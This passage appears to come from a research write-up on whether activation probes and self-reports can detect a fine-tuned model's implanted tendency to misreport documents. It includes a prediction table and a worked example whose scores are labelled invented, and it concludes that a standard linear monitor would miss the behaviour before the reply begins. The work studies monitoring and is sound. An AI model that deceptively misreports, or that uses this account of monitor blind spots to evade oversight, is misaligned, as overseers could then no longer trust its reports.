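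Ferrara's other controls are worth copying. One was a random change to the activations, meant to disturb the model's output as much as the real change did, though the effects closely matched only in the Qwen model. Another was a separate copy of the model that was given only the text and had to guess whether the first copy's computation had changed.

The null result concerns what the models said. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no answer in every usable trial, but its stated confidence distinguished real changes from sham ones with an AUROC of 0.647. This resembles the threshold problem in Qwen3-0.6B and is a reason to record the answer margin alongside the written reply.

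An injected change is different from a trained tendency, so these results don't show whether models can report their tendencies. The same method can still be used to test this. Each self-report about an implanted tendency should be compared with a probe of the same activations and with results from a model that has learned to report such tendencies. If the probe succeeds but the ordinary model's report fails, the information is in the activations but doesn't reach the answer.

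### What each case predicts

The table collects the predictions for activations that a monitor reads before the reply begins. "Original" means the model before fine-tuning.

| Test | Linear | Nonlinear or scattered | Computed on request | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched readers | Pooled linear probe catches up with the prompted probe | Nonlinear probe catches up, or a pooled linear one if the evidence is only scattered | Only the prompted probe works, unless a nonlinear probe learns the rule | Nothing to rank within one model |
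| Erasure at every layer | Prompted probe gets worse, unless the model works out the label again | Little change if nonlinear; may get worse if scattered evidence is linear | Little change | No direction to fit within one model |
| Cache swap | Fine-tuned passage helps even when the original processes the question | Same, perhaps more weakly | Works only when the fine-tuned model processes the question | Answer follows the model that processes the question, unless the cache carries a common shift |
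| Opposite behaviour, same texts | New linear probe works, and the old one may | New nonlinear or pooled probe works | Only prompted probes or self-reports work | Answers to general questions change between models |
| Implanted tendency | $D$ is large for a standard linear probe | $D$ is large for a nonlinear or pooled probe | $D$ is large only after a question | $C$ is large after a general question, or without one if training left a common shift |

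No single test can settle the question. A nonlinear representation and a rule applied on request can give the same results in the first two tests, and only the cache swap directly tests whether the fine-tuned model did the relevant computation while reading the passage.

### A worked example with invented scores

Suppose researchers run all five tests on the model that misreports documents when the languages match. **All the scores in this example are invented.** Except in the last row, they are AUROCs for predicting whether the model will misreport a particular document.

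| Test | Invented scores |
|---|---|
| Matched readers | Pooled linear 0.54; pooled nonlinear 0.97; the same nonlinear probe on the original model 0.96; prompted 0.94; unrelated sentence 0.55 |
| Erasure at every layer | Prompted probe 0.92 after erasure; 0.93 after random erasure |
| Cache swap | Original for both 0.56; fine-tuned passage with original question 0.57; original passage with fine-tuned question 0.91; fine-tuned for both 0.94 |
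| Opposite behaviour, same texts | New pooled linear probe 0.55; old prompted probe 0.88; new prompted probe 0.93; answer margin 0.81 |
| Implanted tendency, texts with no document | Separating new models with the tendency from new controls: standard probe 0.53; answer margin after a general question 0.88 |

The pooled linear probe scored only 0.54, which is evidence against a linear representation. The nonlinear probe scored 0.97, but it probably learned the rule itself, because it does almost as well on a model that never misreports anything. Its score is therefore not good evidence that the model had already reached a conclusion. The result after erasure is consistent with both remaining explanations.

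The cache swap tests whether the fine-tuned model combines the two languages while processing the passage or applies the rule only after the question arrives. When the fine-tuned model processes the passage and the original processes the question, the score is 0.57, hardly higher than when the original does both. When the fine-tuned model processes the question, the score rises to 0.91, even with the original's cache of the passage. The passage's activations therefore seem to supply the two languages, and the fine-tuned weights seem to apply the rule after the question arrives. If the first swap had scored 0.88, the better explanation would have been that the fine-tuned model had already combined the languages in a nonlinear form.

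The old prompted probe scores 0.88 on the model with the opposite rule. A probe that detected matching languages would have scored well below 0.5, so this one seems to detect upcoming misreporting. The answer margin also tracks the new behaviour, but less accurately.

The last row concerns the tendency itself. Ordinary activations on texts with no document barely distinguish new models that have the tendency from controls, but activations on a general question distinguish them fairly well. We would expect this if the tendency is a constant fact about the model that a question brings into the activations.

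We would then conclude that, when asked, the model computes whether it will misreport this document, and that until then its general tendency to do so is implicit in the weights. A standard linear monitor would miss both before the reply begins, even if it were trained on more labels. It might still detect the misreporting once the false report begins.
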